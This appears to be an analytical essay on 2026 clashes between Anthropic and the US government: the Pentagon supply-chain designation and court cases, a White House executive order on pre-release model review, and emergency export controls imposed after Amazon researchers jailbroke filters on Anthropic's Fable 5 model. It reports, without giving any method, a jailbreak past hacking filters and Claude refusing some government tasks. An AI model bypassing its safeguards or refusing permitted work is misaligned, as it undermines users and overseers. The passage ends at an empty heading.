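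In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the 2018-act designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. At the hearing in May, Henderson had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", while Rao had described the model as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

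The department can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin's final order permanently blocks the wider measures but lets the department choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Katsas and Rao were both pivotal, so a model of this dispute needs at least six players, including the four who started it.

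### The arguments for each side

The government's first concern is practical. An army that builds Claude into its planning needs to know that Claude will do what a commander lawfully asks, including in situations nobody foresaw when the contract was signed. Michael said Anthropic's leaders suggested at a December meeting that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, a defense official would understandably dislike that arrangement.

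The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for this fear. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The judges held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had made a similar point in March. It called the company's refusal principled, "even noble", but said the refusal was not speech. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty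 a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic answers that the two limits were only written terms. It could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The department also tested every new version before using it. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security work. Michael's evidence about the overseas operation was that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in it. Amodei told the department before the sanctions that the company had no objection.

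In his memo of 2 March, the main justification for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. The government later dropped that claim in the California case and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many other suppliers could do the same.

Michael's fear of depending on a supplier with its own views is a good reason to buy from someone else, and nobody in the case disputed the department's right to do so. It is a much weaker reason to forbid unrelated companies to trade with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers did not defend such a ban. Whether the department could also keep Claude out of its contractors' work is harder to decide. The broader statute the Washington majority considered gives the government a reasonable argument for doing so, and the California case does not settle that argument.

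### Bargaining in front of an audience

The department could have let the contract lapse, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The dispute's audience helps explain why it went further. Other AI suppliers would learn whether they could attach conditions to military work, and Anthropic's other customers would learn whether the company would abandon its limits under pressure.

Suppose either side would lose 3 on this contract alone by giving way, and each would lose 8 in an open fight. If no later opponents are watching, one side should give way, since losing 3 is better than losing 8. Now suppose each later opponent who sees a side give way will push it harder, making it lose another 2. With n later opponents, giving way means losing 3 + 2n, which is more than 8 once n reaches three, so both sides then prefer to fight.

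They would still both prefer a quiet compromise to a fight. Suppose the fight is worth −8 to each side, and a vaguely worded clause that outsiders could not read as a surrender is worth −3. Either side may still reject the clause in the hope of winning outright. If a public victory is worth 4 to Hegseth, because later suppliers will then sign without argument, and he thinks Amodei will give way to an ultimatum with probability p, the ultimatum is worth 4p − 8(1 − p) on average. That is better than the compromise whenever p is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. Amodei can reason the same way if he thinks Hegseth may back down and simply let the contract end. They can therefore end up in a fight that is worse for both than the compromise, even if neither is spiteful and both made sensible bets.

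The numbers are invented, but parts of the record fit the pattern. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have invited requests from the other contractors. He had just said that other vendors never raised these concerns, which may have led him to overestimate the chance that Amodei would give in. Amodei had equally little room to compromise, because Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

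The best evidence is an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, after seeing the latest draft, saying "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier he had written the memo calling Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. He wrote both, so poor coordination between offices cannot explain the contradiction. Lin concluded that officials were running two tracks, a private negotiation and a public punishment, and that they might well have made a quiet deal once the punishment was over. In terms of the model, the sanctions had already shown other suppliers what happens if they refuse, so the department had less to lose by compromising. Government lawyers drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that officials who wanted to punish Anthropic's speech would not have kept negotiating with it.

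The record does not show why the talks failed. They probably became harder on the day of Michael's email, when The Information published an internal message in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the department of lying about their own agreement.

The model fits less well with the government's argument in court. A threat only makes sense if the other side can escape it by complying, but the government said it feared that Anthropic might tamper with Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause on 27 February would not have saved the company, which would mean that Hegseth's deadline was not a real offer. More likely, the offer was real in February and the lawyers found a different argument later.

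It is also uncertain how much Anthropic would have given up to avoid the fight. The company said that the sanctions, if they stood, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Government lawyers pointed to reports of rising revenue in April and June, but Lin had blocked the sanctions by then, so those figures are weak evidence of what the sanctions would have done. Amodei's refusal may also have earned him support from some customers and employees.

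Later suppliers seem to have taken notice. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. After the September ruling, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. That effect would be narrower than the one Hegseth said he wanted, because companies that avoid public disputes can still ask for limits in private.

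### How other labs and other officials responded

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in his internal message as "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had lost a contract that afternoon, and his message does not establish what OpenAI's terms allowed. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He was negotiating and trying to make Anthropic feel alone, but OpenAI's quick agreement gives his claim some support.

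The comparison has other weaknesses. OpenAI's leaders announced their deal after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and a rival's expulsion made the business more attractive. Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their leaders and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but the people who sign a lab's contracts decide its answer to the Pentagon.

Government officials also differed in how they treated Anthropic, although Trump had given them all the same order. Lin's ruling sorts the agencies by what they did:

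| Response to Trump's order | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products | Treasury; State; Homeland Security; Energy; General Services Administration; Office of Personnel Management; Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Federal Housing Finance Agency |
| Took steps to comply, with no final decision on record | Health and Human Services; Commerce; Veterans Affairs; Securities and Exchange Commission; NASA |
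| No evidence of taking part | Social Security Administration; Federal Reserve Board; National Endowment for the Arts |

The table is weak evidence about the officials' character. Some of these bodies may have had no Claude contract to cancel, and the Federal Reserve is largely independent of the president. Bessent announced on 2 March that the Treasury was ending its use of Claude "at the direction of" the president, but he later became one of the officials most concerned with Mythos. The main change in between was in the technology. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei was discussing collaboration with senior White House officials. News reports cited in the ruling said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Mythos.

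The same administration punished Anthropic in March and courted it in April. Officials changed their behavior more because of a useful new model than because of any change in personnel. Relations shifted again in June, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

### Substitutes for Hegseth and Amodei

Another defense secretary would probably have wanted the "all lawful uses" clause. Military buyers dislike conditions on what they buy, and the majority in Washington found the department's reasons sound. But Hegseth had run the department for months under Anthropic's limits, so a secretary did not have to make the demand at any particular time.

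The sanctions depended more on who was in charge. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment observed that the department bypassed ordinary procurement channels and used a rarely invoked statute. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, joined one brief supporting Anthropic, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers joined another. The briefs are evidence that some people who have held such posts would have acted differently. But Trump was unlikely to choose any of them for his cabinet, and a secretary he might have appointed could have been closer to Hegseth's view.

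Hegseth's designation also mattered less than his announcement suggests. Trump had already ordered the department to phase out Claude, so it would have lost the model even if Hegseth had signed nothing. The designation was needed only to exclude Anthropic from contractors' work and to impose the wider boycott that his lawyers gave up. But Trump might never have taken an interest if Hegseth had not set a deadline. The court record does not show who proposed the president's order. Michael's memo cannot have caused Hegseth's decision, because Michael wrote it three days after the decision was announced. His influence came earlier, when Anthropic's proposals reached the department through him.

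On Anthropic's side, how much Amodei mattered depends on who would have led the company instead. If the head of OpenAI had been in his place, the dispute might have ended in a contract. But Anthropic would more likely have replaced Amodei with one of his co-founders, who had built the company on the same principles and would have faced the same employees. One of them, chief science officer Jared Kaplan, defended the limits under oath. A co-founder would probably have kept both limits but might have written fewer essays. If Lin is right that officials were punishing the publicity more than the refusal, Anthropic could have lost the contract under a quieter chief executive without being sanctioned.

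## The executive order on model review that was cancelled and then signed, 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model, which won the company some goodwill in Washington in April 2026, also prompted the White House to write a policy for models that capable. By May officials had drafted an executive order, and Trump planned to sign it in the Oval Office on the afternoon of Thursday 21 May. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, then signed a slightly different version on 2 June. Both texts are public, so it is easier than in most White House disputes to see what the people who lobbied Trump achieved.

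### The May draft

The draft leaked almost immediately, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints it in full. Most of it dealt with the government's own computers. It set deadlines for securing federal networks, expanded hiring of cybersecurity specialists, and put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws.

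Section 3, which covered AI companies, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could then give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 90 days were counted back from the release to partners, though several news reports said they were counted from public release. A company that wanted to give its partners early access would therefore have released the model to the public even later.

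Developers could decline to take part. The draft stated that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Even this mild text was hard to agree on. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes weeks of bargaining between departments. Commerce wanted to keep leading the testing of models, the intelligence agencies wanted that job too, and Bessent's Treasury was already running much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might approve models the way it approves new drugs, which drew a public rebuke from Wiles. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked for compulsory testing. OpenAI and Anthropic favored the voluntary system, but some industry officials wanted to cut the 90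 days to 14.

David Sacks had stepped down in March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency but still took part in policy discussions. Early in the week of the ceremony, three officials who had worked on the order briefed him: Cairncross, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the White House staff secretary Will Scharf. Sacks asked for a shorter review period but told them he could live with the draft, according to a Washington Post account reprinted elsewhere as *Silicon override* (2026).

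### From the invitations to the cancellation

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the following afternoon (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Officials were still arguing late that night about how burdensome the order would be. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks began to raise objections that night (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). On Thursday morning, the official said, Sacks phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it".

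The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington. Trump told reporters at an Oval Office event about refrigerants that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and he did not want to get in the way of that.

Politico puts these remarks in the morning, while CBS News' *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order* puts them in the early afternoon. A copy of Reuters' *White House postpones Trump's AI signing ceremony, say sources* (2026) that quotes him has a timestamp equivalent to 12:32 pm in Washington, so he had spoken by then. The time matters because, according to one of the Post's sources, Trump talked by phone with executives including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg later on Thursday afternoon, and then told his staff that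 the order could not go forward.

Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow American labs in the race with China, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory. He also worried that companies would have to hold back small updates to existing models, and that a future administration would abuse the system. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that it would not delay minor updates and could not bind a later president. The second reply does not address his concern about abuse, because a later president who wanted compulsory reviews would find the tests, the staff and the habit of cooperation already in place.

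### Who stopped the order

Nearly all the reports say Sacks played a part in the cancellation, but they differ on the roles of Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies compete with the two labs that supported the order. The table compares the reports from Politico, the Post, Semafor and Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*) with the denials that Pigman (2026) collected in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* for the news agency AFP.

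| Account | Sacks | Musk and Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, by Cai and colleagues | Objected on Wednesday night; phoned Trump on Thursday morning | Not named, though one source mentions opposition from other industry leaders |
| Semafor | Helped persuade the White House to call off the order | Also helped persuade it, by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office; no times given |
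| Axios | Spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Spoke with Trump in the same period |
| Washington Post, in *Silicon override* | Spoke with Trump before he decided | Spoke with Trump later on Thursday afternoon |
| Denials in Pigman | Not mentioned | Spoke with Trump only after he had declined to sign |

The Post's story opens by saying that calls from all three men helped persuade Trump, but its chronology puts the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg after Trump had announced his decision.

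If Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump on Thursday afternoon, neither call led him to cancel the order, because both came after the decision.

An earlier call would not settle the matter either. Suppose one serious objection from a trusted businessman was enough to stop Trump. If all three men called in time, he would have cancelled the order even if any one of them had not called, so none was pivotal. If only Sacks called in time, Sacks was pivotal. If Trump needed to hear from all three before he would refuse, each was pivotal. And if he had already made up his mind, none of the calls mattered. An analyst therefore needs to know both who called when and how much persuading Trump needed, and there is much less reporting on the second.

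Musk wrote on X that the Post's claim was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said Zuckerberg, too, spoke to Trump only after that. Both had a reason to play down their part, since many Trump supporters wanted the order. Their timing is still more likely, because it matches the Post's chronology and White House staff could have contradicted it if it was wrong. Axios does not say who supplied its times. Semafor may be partly right even if Musk and Meta are telling the truth, because other people in the industry could have lobbied White House staff before either man spoke to Trump.

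At midday Trump described the signing as postponed. According to the Post, he spoke to the executives by phone that afternoon and only then told his staff that the order could not go forward. Musk and Zuckerberg may therefore have helped turn a short delay into a reopening of the text, though that rests on one unnamed source.

Other explanations don't involve lobbying. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cited some sources who said several chief executives could not attend, and Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send less senior people. The absences may have made the signing easier to cancel, but they don't explain much else. Trump later signed the order with no executives present, and by then the text had changed.

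Trump's own dislike of regulation is a better explanation. A source told Axios that this was the main reason for the delay. *Trump had 'many' concerns about AI draft policy order* (Burns, Miller and Haslett) quotes him from a Politico interview the next morning, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself." If so, Sacks had little persuading to do. But the White House had sent out invitations the day before, so officials who worked with Trump every day expected him to sign. The simplest reading is that he disliked this kind of policy, had not given the draft much thought, and turned against it when Sacks brought it to his attention. On that reading, the call passes Greenstein's first test, at least for the cancellation, because Trump would probably have signed that afternoon without it.

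Greenstein's second test is awkward to apply to Sacks, because it depends on what someone else in the same office would have done, and Sacks had given up his office. His influence came from being able to phone the president. An analyst who picked the players from a list of offices, such as the one in the first section, would have left him out.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the new version on Tuesday 2 June 2026, without a ceremony. The official text of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has that date, but the Federal Register did not publish it until 5 June.

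Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary, lists two notable differences. The maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30. The signed order also adds the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult, where the draft had named only the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, who works for the secretary. The other changes are copy-editing, such as "Federal Government" for "U.S. Government".

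WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles with reviving the proposal, together with Bessent and Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that their models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Officials worked on the order over the weekend. Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting on Monday 1 June, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump decided that the industry would accept a 30-day period, approved the order that night, and left his aides to finish the wording on Tuesday morning.

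A source who spoke to Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) gave Sacks more of the credit. The source said Sacks secured the 30 days and a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. He and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had also pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and contained that clause word for word, so Sacks did not win those two points by stopping the draft. He and Baasch may have won them earlier, while officials were writing it.

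In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks also claimed that the people in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not to small updates. Such an agreement may guide officials, but the relevant wording is the same in both versions of the order.

So the main gain was the shorter period, which Sacks called "a game changer" because labs could now comply without delaying their releases. He had a reasonable case. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model had been covered and had stayed for the full period, reviewers would have had about six models under review at any time under the May draft and about two under the June order. The industry had wanted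 to cut the period by 76 days and got a cut of 60.

The difference in practice could be much smaller. Both versions use the words "up to", and both leave the details to a framework that agencies design with the developers. Under the May draft, a company could have offered 30 days, or none. The 90-day figure mattered mostly because officials could have pressed companies to accept it.

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". His account fits the texts better than either side's claim of victory. Sacks got most of what the industry wanted on the length of reviews, while Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross got the testing system, the NSA's role in it and the Treasury's clearinghouse.

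### Policy by phone call

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who are law scholars, wrote their essay on 26 May, when the order looked abandoned or at least indefinitely delayed. They accept that a 90-day review has real drawbacks, but object that a few last-minute calls stopped a draft that was about as modest as a federal response to frontier AI could be. They blame both the personalities in the White House and the lack of any reliable process for settling disagreements. As long as that continues, they argue, AI policy will depend on "whomever the president happened to talk to last", and stability will have to come from Congress.

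They also argue that if the order were dropped, officials would still intervene in AI, but through private arrangements with each company instead of settled rules. They expect that a serious attack using AI would then bring hurried and heavier regulation. There was already some evidence for the first claim, since officials had treated two companies differently without a formal review system. Kahn reported that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but had not applied the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, a model with nearly the same hacking ability.

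The June order weakens the essay's strongest suggestion, that a few calls could decide whether the policy existed. The calls delayed the policy by twelve days, which moved the deadline for the classified test and the voluntary framework from about 20 July to 1 August. According to WIRED, the delay also held up Bessent's plan to explore a similar arrangement with China. These were modest setbacks, though nobody could know on 21 May that the delay would be so short.

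The calls probably changed the wording. Before the ceremony, Sacks and others in the industry had asked for a shorter period, but the drafters kept the 90 days and cut it only after Trump refused to sign. The agencies might have settled on close to 30 days anyway after meeting with the developers, but the May draft would have allowed them to ask for up to 90, which the signed order does not.

Whether Sacks was pivotal therefore depends on the outcome an analyst measures. He was probably pivotal to the maximum length of a review, but probably not to whether the United States had a voluntary review system by the middle of June. A few-player model that records only whether the order was signed would leave out the one important thing he changed, and a model of the situation on 21 May alone would exaggerate his power.

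Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that opponents of regulation could not have won, despite a sympathetic administration and direct access to the president, because the government had to respond once models could threaten national security. The order's quick revival partly supports this view. Trump had little enthusiasm for the policy but signed it after AI companies themselves told officials that waiting would not make the problem go away. But one reversal within two weeks is too little evidence that the order was inevitable. Some response to Mythos was very likely, but Wiles and Bessent still had to revive this particular order, and a different chief of staff might have let it drop until the next alarming model.

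CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* draws nearly the opposite lesson. It treats the delay and the softer text as evidence that technology executives have an "astonishing sway" over the executive branch. It also notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order may not change much in practice. But if the order mostly extends what companies were already doing, executives gained little by weakening it. That makes it poor evidence of how much they could block, and also poor evidence that powerful models force governments to regulate.

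Frazier and Rozenshtein's criticism of the process is more convincing than their account of who was in control. Trump set aside weeks of negotiation between departments after a call that surprised his own staff, and signing the order later does not make that a good way to decide. The meeting on 1 June was more orderly than one would expect from their essay, since Sacks and his opponents argued in the same discussion and Trump chose a compromise. Their idea that the last person to reach the president wins is also hard to refute, because it fits the cancellation if Sacks called last and the signing if Wiles did, and it can't be used to predict who will be last.

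They described voluntary cooperation as the most this administration would ask of AI companies, but the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models before the end of June.

The signed order also gave some discretion to the director of the NSA, whom few accounts of the dispute discuss. The director decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials, and the test for coverage is secret. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called this a "dangerous precedent" in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). He said the government could use it against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Developers can refuse to take part, which limits the danger, but refusing may be hard for those that want government contracts or permission to share a model more widely.

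## The export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026

The executive order of 2 June ruled out compulsory licences for new AI models. Ten days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. The company switched both off for every customer that night, and the public version did not return until July.

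An export control bars companies from sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American system for civilian technology. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a published rule or public comment period. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), nobody had yet enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

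### From Amazon's report to Lutnick's letter

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable's filters (a "jailbreak") and reported it to Anthropic.

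According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding that day on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials suggested that he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he phoned Bessent within hours. Bessent was an obvious choice because he had been leading the response to Mythos, largely out of concern for banks. Jassy told him that he worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) instead cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said that the administration had asked the company for feedback. Both accounts come from people who know Amazon's side and make Jassy look less like an informer.

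On Friday morning Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss a response. Officials say when they tried to reach Dario Amodei, they heard he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. He then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, was on some of them.

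An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had 90 minutes from 1 pm to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and the filters were sound. Fortune (2026) reported that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Lutnick signed it, but it is unclear who drafted it. Kessler's staff are the most likely to have written it, since their bureau issues such letters. Whoever wrote it was in a hurry. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

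Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic did not test the limits of the controls' wording. It had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, and some of its own employees were foreign. By about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone.

### How serious was the danger?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. He said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials said they had "proof" and that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings.

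Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Later that month, after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, it tested eight other models on the most worrying example. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could do what Fable had done. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could have contradicted it. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was "way out of line". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked officials to lift the controls.

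Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon found, but the government's case is stronger on the broader question of whether Anthropic's filters were reliable. Anthropic was selling the public a model whose dangerous abilities it had blocked with filters, and outsiders got past one of those filters within two days. Even if that first discovery was harmless, an official could reasonably wonder what outsiders would find in a month.

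Officials also had older complaints. A few weeks earlier they had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign telecommunications company with suspected links to China could use Mythos. People close to Anthropic say it cut the company off promptly when asked. The Washington Post reported that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and an account in which the controls were coming anyway is convenient for Amazon. But the Post is not the only source for the earlier threat, which the White House confirmed to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026).

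Jassy's call therefore probably determined when the government acted, and perhaps whether it acted against Fable as well as Mythos. The government might have imposed controls without him, since at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and any of those calls might have been enough. Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right that officials checked Amazon's claim before acting on it, but they had only about a day.

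### Why the remedy was an export control

None of the officials who handled the first hours could order a model off the market. Cairncross's office coordinates cybersecurity policy, and the June order he had helped write was voluntary. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could examine a model but not ban it. Bessent knew the banks and business trusted him, but his department had no authority over AI models. Its nearest power was to impose sanctions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* judges an even shakier basis than export law. Congress has exempted "informational materials" from those sanctions, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the quick letter to a single company.

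Lutnick's department could use that letter, and he could send it in an afternoon. Kessler testified that it needed no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. The letter let officials bypass three veto players, which made it attractive to those in a hurry. They also didn't have to reconcile the ban with Trump's own programme to promote exports of American AI.

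Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. The officials feared a bypass that any user might try, but export law governs access by foreigners. Read literally, the letter let every American keep using Fable with the flaw unrepaired, while it shut out hospitals in allied countries. It also shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic, some of whom, Rozenshtein observed, might have been needed to fix the flaw. Fable came off sale in the United States only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

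Export law also shaped the reasons Lutnick gave. He cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and wrote that officials feared the models could reach them, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. This fits the earlier worry about the telecommunications company better than Amazon's report. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. If so, an export control was a more sensible response than it looked, but that still doesn't explain why the ban covered Canadians.

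It is unclear whether the controls were lawful. Fable's users receive its answers but not the model itself, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. But Rozenshtein found the government's theory at least plausible, because the regulations define "technology" broadly enough that it might include some of a model's answers. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

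Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the export controls on the lack of a milder option. He wants Congress to create a review agency that could respond to a narrow jailbreak with a patch and extra monitoring, and reserve emergency orders for acute threats. He is surely right that a patch would have been more proportionate. But the letter was less rigid than he suggests, since Lutnick later amended it to exempt named organisations and could have included such exemptions from the start.

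Lutnick's character probably did not matter much here. He did gain from the letter. Axios reported that he had been out of favour for straying off message and that the Anthropic affair "put him back in the game". But by Friday afternoon Wiles's meeting had taken place, and Bessent and Cairncross were pressing Amodei to withdraw the model. Another commerce secretary would have needed a strong reason to refuse them. In Greenstein's terms, Lutnick's signature was indispensable because the law gave the power to his department, but there is little evidence that he was personally indispensable.

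### How access returned

Amodei spent the weekend calling officials, without success. Three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, were due at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, with further meetings planned at the CIA and with the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Chris Fall of CAISI also held technical meetings. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted filters that nobody could bypass, and many experts say no company knows how to make them.

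On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos (Reddie 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which, if true of the old ones, makes it hard to see why Fable had to come down within 90 minutes.

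Several officials blamed the affair on Anthropic's manner. One source told Axios that the company and the administration "just speak in different languages", and another suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough. Anthropic did send different people, including Tom Brown, a co-founder with a technical background. He talked to Lutnick and Cairncross several times over the first weekend and could go through the model's behavior line by line with government specialists. A source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) denied that Brown had replaced Amodei. Brown's arrival coincided with a new filter and a list of promises, so we can't tell from this episode whether a more congenial negotiator made the difference.

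A more accommodating chief executive might still have avoided the letter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the letter would never have come if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. But the new filter took longer than 90 minutes to build, so any chief executive who agreed on Friday would have had to take Fable down anyway. By agreeing, the company would have avoided the legal order and perhaps some of the delay. It would also have conceded that one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a product, a standard that Anthropic thought would halt new releases across the industry.

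### GPT-5.6

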